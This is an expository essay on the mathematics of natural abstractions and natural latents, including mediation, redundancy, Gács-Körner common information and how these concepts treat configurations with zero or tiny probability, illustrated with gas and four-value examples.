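# Are natural abstractions defined for situations that never occur?

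## What is a natural abstraction, and what does its definition start from?

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds should arrive at because the same information appears in many places in the world. Temperature is a standard example. In a gas at thermal equilibrium, measuring any small portion gives the temperature of the whole, so temperature is useful to anyone who wants to predict one portion from another, whatever their other interests. Trees, pencils and the rotation speed of a gear are other candidates.

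The gas example depends on every portion of the gas having the same temperature. Suppose someone heats one end of the container, so that a thermometer on the left reads 300 kelvin and one on the right reads 400. One person might say that the temperature of the gas is the average, while another might say that the gas has no single temperature. Both answers fit every measurement ever made on a gas at equilibrium, so people who had only encountered such gases would have had no reason to find out which they meant.

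The formal theory of natural abstractions starts from a probability distribution, and a distribution over gases at equilibrium assigns zero probability to the unevenly heated gas. Whether the theory applies to such cases depends on its exact definitions, which use a few terms from probability.

### Terms from probability

An observable is a part of the world that someone can measure. Observables are written X1, X2 and so on. A configuration assigns a value to every observable. A probability distribution gives each configuration a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. The distribution's support is the set of configurations with probability greater than zero.

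Consider a toy gas with two portions, X1 and X2. Each portion is either hot or cold, and each contains one molecule that sits on either the left or the right side of its portion. A portion then has four possible states, and the pair has sixteen configurations. At equilibrium the two temperatures always match, hot and cold are equally likely, and the position of each molecule is like a separate toss of a fair coin. Eight configurations therefore have probability 1/8 each, and these eight make up the support. The other eight, in which one portion is hot and the other cold, have probability zero. (In a real gas the portions agree only with probability very close to 1. The toy version makes the agreement exact.)

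Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a distribution with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely configurations. Conditional entropy, H(X2 | X1), is the average uncertainty about X2 that remains once X1 is known. In the toy gas, X2 alone has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing X1 reveals the temperature and leaves only the position of the other molecule unknown, so H(X2 | X1) is 1 bit. The 1-bit difference is the information that the portions share. When a conditional entropy is zero, the known variable determines the other.

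A latent is a variable that people don't observe directly but include in a model to explain what they do observe. For example, the temperature of the gas is a latent when considered as a variable in addition to the states of the gas's individual portions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want of them), developed the theory of natural abstractions over several years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he stated the hypothesis as three claims: many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) instead divides the idea into two hypotheses that people sometimes conflate.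 The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information are a good mathematical description of those abstractions.

Either part could be true without the other. Minds might converge on concepts that the mathematics of redundancy describes badly, or redundancy might be well defined while different minds used different portions of it. A spinning gear, for example, has more redundant quantities than people use as concepts. Any small patch of its metal is enough to work out both its rotation speed and its temperature, so both are redundant. Any weighted sum of the two is also redundant, but no one thinks in such sums. On Chan, Lang and Jenner's reading, redundancy defines a pool of information, and natural abstractions are a small and roughly discrete selection from it.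 They add that no existing theorem explained the discreteness.

The empirical evidence for universality is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to babies, who learn a word from a handful of examples and so must have picked out the likely referents beforehand, and to neural networks that contain representations people can interpret. Chan, Lang and Jenner also cite evidence against universality, including networks that learned different representations of the same task despite having the same architecture and receiving the training data in the same order. They illustrate one version of universality with a person who has never seen snow. Such a person lacks the concept but would acquire it from very few examples. In this version, encounters with instances determine the concept, and our imagined observers never encountered the unevenly heated gas.

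### From information at a distance to natural latents

Wentworth's definitions of abstraction changed over the years. He first looked for abstractions in the information about one part of the world that still matters far away from it, an idea he set out in his post *The Telephone Theorem*. If a gear sits inside nested layers, and information about the inside of a layer can reach the outside only through that layer, then the amount of information about the gear can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. It cannot fall below zero, so it levels off. Far from the gear, noise has wiped out all the information except what each layer passes on almost perfectly to the next. In their proof, Chan, Lang and Jenner summarize each layer by the probability distribution over states of the innermost part, given the state of that layer.

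This made the abstraction depend on the choice of layers. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other broadcasting the heart rates of the people inside. Layers drawn along one beam give a different summary from layers drawn along the other.

Wentworth's next definition, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, needs no layers and starts from a set of variables, their joint distribution and a value for each variable. One then picks a variable at random and replaces its value with one drawn from the distribution conditional on all the others. Any information about the original values that survives many repetitions must have been present in more than one place. Wentworth's smallest example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, each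 can always be restored from the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each step carries roughly a 20% risk of losing the original value, and after a hundred steps almost nothing remains.

The two versions of the coin example differ in their support, the set of configurations with positive probability. With a perfect record, "coin heads, record tails" has probability zero, so the procedure can never reach it. With a faulty record, every configuration has positive probability, and Wentworth notes that the procedure eventually loses all information about its starting point, although in large systems this can take so long that it hardly matters in practice. Information about the starting point can therefore survive exactly only if some configurations have probability zero.

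Natural latents are the current formalization of natural abstractions. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced their mathematics, presents them as a simplification and generalization of the earlier results that also handles approximation well. Like the older definitions, natural latents start from a probability distribution. The layers of the Telephone theorem yield a summary only through conditional probabilities, and resampling draws its new values from a given distribution. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* states explicitly that any procedure for calculating natural latents takes a representation of a distribution as its input. The next part of this section gives the two conditions that make a latent natural.

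The same observables can have different natural latents under different distributions. Suppose two switches always match on half of all days and are always opposite on the other half, and each switch is up as often as it is down. Over all days, the position of one switch gives no information about the other, so a model needs no latent to connect them. Over the matching days alone, the position they share is a natural latent. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves a condition that rules out this kind of change. If a latent is approximately natural for a mixture of distributions, and stays so when the proportions of the mixture change, then it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture.

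The definitions also need a division of the world into observables. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles whose positions are always either both positive or both negative. The system contains redundant information if the variables are the two positions, but none if they are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Both descriptions cover the same facts, and physicists use both.

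In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that the probabilities reflect what an observer is able to know, so concepts can rest on them even if the world is deterministic. A person looking at a billiard table can locate a ball only to within a fraction of a millimetre. Each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction, so the person soon can no longer predict where the balls will be, even if their paths are fully determined. Many states of the table produce the same observation. The distribution describes the resulting uncertainty, so it depends on the observer as well as the table.

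### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent satisfies two conditions. The symbol Λ (lambda) stands for the latent.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of each other once the latent is known. For two observables:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ)

In the toy gas, Λ is the common temperature. If the gas is hot, four configurations are possible, one for each arrangement of the two molecules. Each has probability 1/4, which matches the formula's 1/2 times 1/2. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

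Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent. There must be functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

or, in terms of entropy, H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0. The toy gas meets this condition too, since either portion is enough to settle whether the gas is hot or cold. For approximate natural latents these entropies may be small instead of zero.

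Each condition alone is easy to satisfy with a latent of no interest. The complete state of X1 mediates between X1 and X2, because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. But this latent includes the position of the molecule in X1, which X2 does not reveal, so it fails redundancy. A constant latent, which has the same value whatever happens, satisfies redundancy trivially but fails mediation whenever the observables have anything in common. Temperature satisfies both conditions because it contains everything that the portions share and nothing else.

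A die of unknown bias is the other standard example. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation. A single roll is poor evidence about the bias, so to get redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell suppose a thousand rolls and treat the first 500 as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, which makes the bias an approximate natural latent over the two halves.

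Some distributions have no natural latent, or only a trivial one. The "with probability 1" condition above is strict because it requires something computed from X1 to always equal something computed from X2. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of such a shared quantity. A coin and its faulty record have no exact natural latent because, although they share information, no quantity that varies is certain to come out the same from both.

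### Translation between two agents

These two conditions matter mainly because of a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund", where a redund is a latent that satisfies redundancy. If Λ mediates between the observables, and Λ′ is redundant over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′.

Their intuition is that any information common to X1 and X2 has to pass through the mediator, Λ. Λ′ can be read off from either X1 or X2, so it is common to both and must have passed through Λ. In the exact case, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given that value, which means it cannot vary. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′. The published proof uses diagrams of probabilistic dependence, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact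 alternative using mutual information.

Wentworth and Lorell also work through a numerical example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand and notes which side comes up more often in each. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority side is almost redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches. By the theorem, the bias should almost determine the majority side, and the calculation leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

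Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant latent. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. If a distribution has two natural latents, each determines the other, so they differ only in the labels of their values.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell take their problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two theories can make identical predictions but have entirely different internal structures. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen. She has this guarantee if her latent is natural, because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. For example, if Bob describes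 the gas by the motion of every molecule in one portion, Alice's latent, the temperature, can still be computed from his description.

Only this kind of latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob's permitted choices include X1 and X2, so her latent can be a function of whatever he picks only if it meets the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X1 and also a function of X2.

The translation guaranteed by the theorem may still be hard to carry out. Chan, Lang and Jenner, writing about the earlier definitions, gave the example of an encryption-like scrambling that is easy to perform but practically impossible to undo, even though the scrambled version contains enough information to determine the original. The theorem also doesn't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give only an intuitive argument that they do. They argue that a system with little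 room to store information has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and that a system that cannot trust any single input has reason to track what many inputs repeat.

The guarantee also has premises. Alice and Bob must divide the relevant part of the world into the same observables. Each of their latents must account for all the dependence between those observables, exactly or nearly so. Alice must have a natural latent to work with, which not every distribution supplies. Above all, the two must make the same predictions about the observables. For every configuration x,

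P(X = x | Alice's model) = P(X = x | Bob's model)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition Agreement on Observables. The agents can still disagree about other parts of the world, and the condition does not by itself restrict their latents.

The condition applies to every configuration, including the gas with one hot portion and one cold one. If Alice and Bob have both learned from gases at equilibrium, both may give that gas probability zero. They then agree that it will not occur, so they satisfy the condition there too. Does that agreement also settle what temperature the gas would have, in each one's sense of the word, if it did occur?

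## Does the definition cover a configuration that has probability zero?

The definition does not cover a configuration that has probability zero. Redundancy requires two functions to agree "with probability 1", so it places no constraint on such a configuration, and neither does mediation. Alice and Bob can therefore agree on every probability, and each have an exact natural latent, but give opposite answers about the gas with one hot portion and one cold one. However, an exact natural latent can carry information only if some configurations have probability zero.

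### A four-value example

A relabelled version of the toy gas shows both facts. X1 and X2 each take one of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. (One can read 1 and 2 as the two cold states of a portion, and 3 and 4 as the two hot ones.) The latent is "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4. The environment produces only pairs that match in this respect:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
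| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

As in the toy gas, the latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Here f1 and f2 apply the same rule to different observables, and they agree on all eight pairs with positive probability.

For the pair (1,3), the rule for X1 gives f1(1) = low, but the rule for X2 gives f2(3) = high. This contradiction doesn't violate redundancy because the pair has probability zero, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either function. The pair is a mismatched combination, meaning an unrealized configuration (one that the environment never produces) whose parts all occur separately but indicate different values of the latent.

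Suppose next that X1 could take the value 5, which appears in no configuration with positive probability. Then 5 is a new part. No condition uses f1(5), so f1(5) could be low, high or some third label. In the pair (5,3) only X2 has a label, and in (5,5) neither observable does.

The definition gives a latent value for each familiar part of a mismatched combination, but not for the pair. X1 equals 1 a quarter of the time, and the latent is low whenever it does, so someone who examines only X1 is fully justified in choosing the label "low". Someone who examines only X2 = 3 is equally justified in choosing "high".

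One way to see how much is missing is to count the possible rules. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell treat the distribution over observables as fixed and define a latent by the conditional probabilities P(Λ | X), which specify how to choose the latent's value for each configuration. These enter the joint distribution only through a product:

P(X = x, Λ = λ) = P(X = x) × P(Λ = λ | X = x)

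At (1,3) the first factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the second factor is. Under the definition, one can therefore fill in the eight unrealized pairs in any way. With the labels "low" and "high" there are 2⁸ = 256 ways. All of them produce the same joint distribution, so all satisfy mediation and redundancy equally well.

Alice might base her latent on X1 and Bob might base his on X2. They then disagree about all eight unrealized pairs. The translation theorem still holds, because "Alice's latent determines Bob's" means that it does so with probability 1, and the pairs they disagree about have probability zero.

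A third person might answer that a mismatched pair is neither low nor high. This is also a rule for the eight pairs, though it can look neutral because it adds nothing to the observations. Allowing "neither" as a third label raises the number of ways to label the pairs from 256 to 3⁸ = 6,561, and the definition gives no more reason to choose "neither" for all eight than to choose any other labeling.

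### Why the possible pairs form blocks

Every exact natural latent over two observables with finitely many values produces a square arrangement of zeros like the one in the table, and both conditions contribute to that arrangement.

Redundancy divides the possible pairs into groups. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) describes the standard tool, a graph with one point for each value of X1 and one for each value of X2. A line joins two points if the corresponding pair has positive probability, and f1 and f2 must agree wherever there is a line. In the example, a line joins X1 = 1 to X2 = 2, so f1(1) = f2(2). Another joins X2 = 2 to X1 = 2, so f2(2) = f1(2). The latent must therefore be constant on each connected component of the graph. The example has two components, one containing all the 1s and 2s and the other all the 3s and 4s.

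Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the latent, so within each component, every value of X1 must be able to occur with every value of X2. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) describes the result as a disjoint union of rectangles, with independence inside each. With its rows and columns suitably ordered, the table has blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Within a block, the rows are multiples of one another.

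The latent can only be the name of the block, up to a change of labels. It can't vary within a block, because then it wouldn't be redundant. It also can't give two blocks the same label, because the name of the block is itself redundant, and by the theorem from the previous section a mediator determines every redundant latent.

*Natural Latents: The Math* uses a weaker form of redundancy, under which X1 and X2 need only give the same information about the latent and need not determine it. A latent of this kind can include irrelevant noise. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include a coin's bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. The blocks survive this change. At any possible pair (x1, x2), the weaker condition gives

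P(Λ | X1 = x1) = P(Λ | X1 = x1, X2 = x2) = P(Λ | X2 = x2)

and one can carry these equalities along the lines of the graph as before. Everything in the latent that bears on the observables still comes from the name of the block. At (1,3), the conflict is now between two probability distributions for the latent instead of two values.

### Unrealized combinations of familiar parts

For an exact natural latent, every unrealized combination of parts that do occur is mismatched, meaning that its parts don't all point to the same value. So there are no easy cases where the parts agree and the concept would extend to an unrealized combination without dispute.

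The proof is short and uses only the definition. Suppose that X1 = a and X2 = b each have positive probability, and that f1(a) = f2(b) = λ. Whenever X1 is a, the latent is λ, and the same holds whenever X2 is b. Mediation therefore gives

P(X1 = a, X2 = b) = P(Λ = λ) × P(X1 = a | Λ = λ) × P(X2 = b | Λ = λ)

= P(X1 = a) × P(X2 = b) / P(Λ = λ)

All three probabilities in the last line are positive, so the pair has positive probability and belongs to the support. A pair of familiar parts can have probability zero only if f1(a) and f2(b) differ. In the example, the formula gives the pair (1,2) a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/8, as in the table.

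When both portions of the gas are at the same ordinary temperature, even an arrangement of molecules that no one will ever encounter has a tiny positive probability. It is therefore in the support, and the latent has a value there.

The same argument works for any number of observables. If the parts of a configuration are all familiar and all give the same value for the latent, mediation makes the probability of the whole configuration a product of positive factors. So if a configuration of familiar parts has probability zero, at least two of its parts must give different values. For example, 999 of a thousand portions of gas may be hot and one cold. Redundancy has no rule for choosing the majority's value, because it requires each portion alone to determine the latent, and the cold portion gives a different value from the rest.

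This result depends on mediation. Suppose that the pair (1,2) never occurs, while (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2) each have probability 1/6 and the four high pairs keep their probability of 1/8. The low/high latent is still redundant, and both values in the missing pair indicate "low", so this would be one of the easy cases if redundancy were enough. But given "low", X1 = 1 has probability 1/3 and so does X2 = 2, and their product is 1/9 instead of zero. The observables are no longer independent given the latent, so the latent is not natural. On Csirmaz's analysis, a block can fail to be an independent rectangle in two ways. Either a corner is missing, as here, or all four corners are possible but their probabilities are in the wrong proportions.

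### Distributions without zeros

If every pair has positive probability, f1(a) must equal f2(b) for every a and every b. For a fixed b, f1(a) therefore has the same value for every a, so the latent is constant. A constant satisfies mediation only if X1 and X2 are independent, so a distribution without zeros has a trivial natural latent if they are independent and no exact natural latent otherwise.

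Wentworth and Lorell call probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents, and add that probabilities near zero play the same role in the approximate case. They were trying to explain why natural latents in physics so often go with distributions of a particular exponential form, the kind that maximizes entropy. A standard result, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, would supply that form, but it requires every configuration to have positive probability, which excludes the very distributions they wanted to apply it to. They leave open whether some version of the argument can avoid this problem.

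The discussion under their post uses the gas as an example. If one small region gives an estimate of 10°C, the probability that another gives 20°C must be approximately zero, because otherwise the first region would not be enough to determine the temperature of the second.

The same fact matters in statistics. Boege surveys what is known about a rule called the Intersection property, which concerns three variables A, X and Y. Under this rule, if X gives no further information about A once one knows Y, and Y gives none once one knows X, then A is independent of X and Y together. The theory of graphical models (diagrams of probabilistic dependence) relies on the rule in several places. The rule holds whenever all configurations have positive probability.

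A redundant latent that varies breaks the rule. Either observable alone determines the latent, so the other adds nothing, yet the latent depends on both. Boege works out the smallest case, where all three variables are binary. There the rule can fail only if X and Y always match or always differ, so half of the eight configurations have probability zero. Statisticians assume positive probabilities to exclude such cases, but the concepts in a theory of exact natural latents have to come from them.

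Many familiar distributions, such as a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over two quantities, have no suitable zeros. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a post on how nearly a latent can meet both conditions, argues that such a pair has no informative exact natural latent if the correlation is imperfect. The two quantities may predict each other very closely, but no non-constant function of one is certain to equal a function of the other.

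### The common information of Gács and Körner

Information theorists studied redundancy without mediation long before anyone wrote about natural latents. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much common randomness two people can extract from two correlated sources if each person observes only one source. The answer, now called the Gács-Körner common information, is the entropy of the largest variable that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2.

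*Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation of the information theory package dit, explains the quantity as a game. The players know the joint distribution but can't communicate. In each round, each player learns the value of one observable and writes down a symbol. Their symbols must always match, and they want the symbols to have as much entropy as possible. In the four-value example, the players can write "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4, which gives them 1 bit per round. They can't do better, because the player who sees X1 = 1 can't tell whether the other player sees 1 or 2.

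Unlike this game, Gács and Körner's setting lets the players collect a long sequence of rounds before writing anything. It also lets them remain slightly uncertain about each other's answer, provided that the uncertainty per round shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. Neither allowance increases the common information. Ahlswede and Körner (2006) prove a stronger version of the result in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a 1974 manuscript published much later. Even when an encoder that sees both sources helps the players, the common information is still the entropy of the block's name.

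Ahlswede and Körner note that the quantity may seem unsatisfactory because it "depends only on the zeroes" of the table of joint probabilities. *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information* (2016) makes the needed qualification explicit. The zeros alone determine the common variable, but its entropy also depends on the total probability of each block. If the low block had probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the players would still write "low" and "high", but they would get only 0.47 bits per round. Changes of probability inside a block have no effect.

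If the pair (2,3) instead occurs once in a thousand rounds, and the other eight probabilities are slightly lower as a result, the graph gains one line, from X1 = 2 to X2 = 3, which connects the two components. Redundancy now requires f1(2) = f2(3). But f1(2) was the label for everything low and f2(3) the label for everything high, so the two labels must be the same. The players can be sure of agreeing only if they write the same label in every round, so the common information falls from 1 bit to 0.

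This happens for any positive value of the new probability, however small. Yet the mutual information between X1 and X2 (the number of bits that each gives about the other) falls only from 1 to about 0.992. *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post that connects this older work to natural latents, has a similar example. If X2 is a copy of a fair coin toss, and a fresh toss replaces the copy 1% of the time, the common information drops from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information drops only to 0.955.

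The loss is easier to understand in terms of what the players know about each other. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) relates common information to common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Before the change, a player who sees 1 knows that the other sees 1 or 2, and that the other knows the same about them. After the change, a player who sees X1 = 1 still knows that X2 is 1 or 2. But the other player can't rule out that X1 is 2, and someone who saw X1 = 2 would have to allow that X2 might be 3. So "low" is no longer common knowledge in any round, even though the exceptional pair almost never occurs.

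With more than two blocks, joining two of them removes only part of the common information. Suppose there were three equally likely blocks, low, medium and high, which carry 1.58 bits of common information. A rare pair that joined low to medium would merge those two and leave high separate, and the common information would fall to about 0.92 bits. The remaining information would only distinguish high from everything else. It would be redundant but no longer natural, because it wouldn't account for the strong dependence inside the merged block.

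In the four-value example, the new pair leaves no exact natural latent, because the only redundant latents are constants and a constant can't explain the 0.992 bits that the observables still share. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) notes that the common information equals the mutual information only if the two observables are independent given the name of the block. This independence is the condition for an exact natural latent.

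Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure in 1975, based on mediation. It is the smallest amount of information about the observables that a latent can carry and still make them independent. It is never less than the mutual information, whereas the Gács-Körner quantity is never more. For the coin and the record that is wrong one time in ten, *two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives 0 bits of Gács-Körner information, 0.531 bits of mutual information and 0.873 bits of Wyner's quantity. An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal, as in the original four-value table, where each is 1 bit. Ahlswede and Körner prove that Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information exactly when the Gács-Körner quantity does. They deny that any one measure is the right notion of common information, since each applies to a different problem about who can see what. Wyner's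 measure at least depends on all the probabilities in the table, but it too gives no value to a pair that never occurs, since such a pair contributes nothing to the independence the measure requires.

The distinction between low and high exists because the eight mismatched pairs never occur, and these are exactly the pairs where it has no value. Extending the distribution to include them would not supply one. If (2,3) had positive probability, redundancy would apply to it, but would require "low" and "high" to be the same label. Adding a new value to X1 need not merge the labels. If 5 began to occur in X1, and only with 3 or 4 in X2, redundancy would make f1(5) high and preserve the distinction. Until 5 occurs, redundancy does not determine f1(5).

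All of this concerns the exact conditions. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post offering a prize for a theorem about approximate redundancy, calls those conditions too restrictive to have much practical relevance. A defender of natural abstractions can therefore reply that a sensible observer never gives (2,3) a probability of exactly zero, and that even a very small probability might be enough to define the concept for that pair.

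## Do expectations about cases that never occur settle the matter?

Expectations about cases that never occur do little to settle how the concept applies to them. An agent can give a positive probability, rather than zero, to every configuration, including the gas with one hot portion and one cold one. The conditions for a natural latent then apply to that gas too, but only as strongly as its probability allows, so an agent can give a very improbable configuration almost any label.

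This defence of natural abstractions holds that the theory concerns the probabilities an agent's model assigns to configurations of the environment (the predictive distribution), not the frequencies with which those configurations occur (the empirical distribution). Wentworth and Lorell state their translation theorem for predictive distributions. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth (2024) describes Alice and Bob as agreeing in the sense that whenever they find a way to bet on something observable, their odds turn out to be roughly the same. People can quote odds on events that never happen, so on this view the concept should apply to those events too.

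### Never occurring and having probability zero

"Never occurs" can mean several things. A configuration may be absent from the whole history of the environment. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and nearly all will never come up, but anyone who trusts the shuffle gives each order the same positive probability. A configuration may also be absent only from one agent's data. Someone who has worked only with gases at equilibrium has no record of an unevenly heated gas, although a room with a radiator contains one.

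An agent can expect something physically impossible if it doesn't know the law that forbids it, as inventors of perpetual motion machines did. An event that has probability zero under a model can still happen. For example, a model that spreads probability evenly over all lengths between 0 and 1 metre gives each exact length probability zero, but any stick shorter than a metre has one of those lengths.

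A sensible agent therefore has good reason not to assign zero probability to configurations merely because they are missing from the record. But assigning them a small positive probability accomplishes little.

### One chance in a million

Suppose Alice and Bob both give the eight mismatched pairs in the four-value example a total probability of one in a million, spread evenly. Each mismatched pair then has probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, and the eight matching pairs keep almost exactly 1/8 each. Since every pair is now possible, no exact natural latent exists, but there are very good approximate ones.

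Alice's latent again follows X1. Mediation holds exactly, because once Alice knows that X1 is low, X2 tells her nothing about whether X1 is 1 or 2. X1 determines the label completely. X2 indicates the wrong label one time in a million, so with p = 10⁻⁶,

H(Λ | X2) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ≈ 0.000021 bits

Bob's latent follows X2, and its errors are the mirror image of Alice's. The two latents again disagree about all eight mismatched pairs without violating the translation theorem. The theorem now limits the uncertainty about Alice's label, given Bob's, to about 0.00004 bits, and the actual uncertainty is 0.000021 bits.

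Other rules do just as well:

| Rule for mismatched pairs | Mediation error (bits) | H(Λ given X1) | H(Λ given X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.000021 |
| Follow X2 | 0 | 0.000021 | 0 |
| Low if either part is low | almost 0 | 0.000011 | 0.000011 |
| High if either part is high | almost 0 | 0.000011 | 0.000011 |
| Neither low nor high | 0.000001 | 0.000021 | 0.000021 |

All 6,561 ways of labeling the eight pairs "low", "high" or "neither" satisfy redundancy to about 0.00002 bits and mediation to within 0.000002 bits.

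Could an agent simply choose the rule with the smallest errors? An identity in *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, which holds for any distribution over two observables, helps to compare them:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

Here I stands for mutual information. For labels that depend only on the pair, the left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the information that the latent carries about the observables, minus the information the observables share, plus the mediation error. This measure is about twice as large for "neither" as for each of the other four rules in the table, because a third label carries additional information. That counts slightly against "neither", which looked like the neutral answer. The other four rules are practically tied.

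Symmetry explains the tie. Swapping X1 and X2 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does swapping low and high values. But the first swap turns "follow X1" into "follow X2", and the second turns "low if either part is low" into "high if either part is high". A criterion that depends only on the probabilities therefore cannot rank one member of such a pair above the other.

Adding observables does produce a preference between latents. Suppose there are three portions of gas, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of differing from the other two. A latent that follows the majority has a redundancy error of 0.000021 bits for each portion and almost no mediation error. A latent that follows X1 has redundancy errors of about 0.00004 bits for the other two portions and a mediation error of about 0.00002 bits. So an agent who minimizes errors will choose the latent that follows the majority,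 though exact redundancy gave no reason to prefer it.

This preference depends on how the agent divides the gas. If the left half is hot and the right half is cold, dividing the gas into two portions on the left and one on the right makes the majority "hot", and the opposite division makes the majority "cold". An even division results in a tie again.

Raising the probability of a mismatch doesn't help either. If mismatched pairs made up 10% of cases, "follow X1" would have a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, out of the label's one bit. The distinction would no longer be close to natural, and the choice between the rules would still be symmetric.

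### Errors as averages

The approximate conditions tolerate so many rules because they measure errors as averages weighted by probability. Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy for redundancy and a quantity called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for mediation. The divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all configurations x. For mediation, P is the joint distribution of the observables and the latent, and Q is what that distribution would be if the observables were independent given the latent. Every term carries the factor P(x), so an improbable configuration contributes little unless the logarithm is enormous.

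Alice's label for the pair (1,3) is "low". Someone who saw only X2 = 3 would have given that label a probability of one in a million, a surprise of about 20 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). This is a severe local failure of redundancy, but it occurs only one time in a million, so it adds just 0.00002 bits to the expected surprise.

Limiting the average surprise lets mismatched pairs take any label, but limiting the worst case instead would rule out any label that distinguishes low from high. Suppose the surprise had to stay below 1 bit at every possible pair, for someone who sees either observable. The label at each pair would then need a probability above one half given X1, and also above one half given X2. The most probable label given X1 would therefore have to equal the most probable label given X2 at all sixteen pairs, which is possible only if the label is constant.

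The errors in the published examples are much larger than 0.00002 bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of Carol and her two batches of coin flips, the bound of 0.12 comes from a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The four-value latents would have an error that large only if about one case in 150 were a mismatched pair.

The coin example also shows that an average can hide cases where the concept hardly applies. A thousand flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03. If the bias is that close to one half, knowing the majority side in one batch barely helps predict the majority side in the next, and the uncertainty is roughly a full bit. Such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities under Carol's prior, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. Even though that average is small, "the side it favours" is close to undefined for a nearly fair coin, as far as these data can show.

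Gaussian distributions require even larger tolerances. For two Gaussian variables that are almost perfectly correlated, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that any latent with no mediation error has nearly half a bit of redundancy error per observable. Balancing the two kinds of error still leaves each at about a fifth of a bit. A tolerance of that size would admit the rules in the table even if mismatched pairs made up 3% of cases.

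### Answers from the shape of a model

A predictive model can nevertheless contain a definite answer. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes the simplest exact mediator for a Gaussian pair: a hidden bell-curve quantity Z produces both observables, and each observable adds independent noise of its own. If the observables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the model's best estimate of Z is

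√ρ (X1 + X2) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is close to 1, this is close to the plain average of X1 and X2. The formula gives a value for every pair of readings, however far apart they are.

Suppose Alice uses a model of this kind for two thermometers in the same gas, each accurate to about 1 kelvin, and has no strong prior opinion about the temperature. One thermometer then reads 300 kelvin and the other reads 400. Her model gives a temperature of 350 kelvin, with an uncertainty of less than 1 kelvin. It also assigns a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to readings that far apart.

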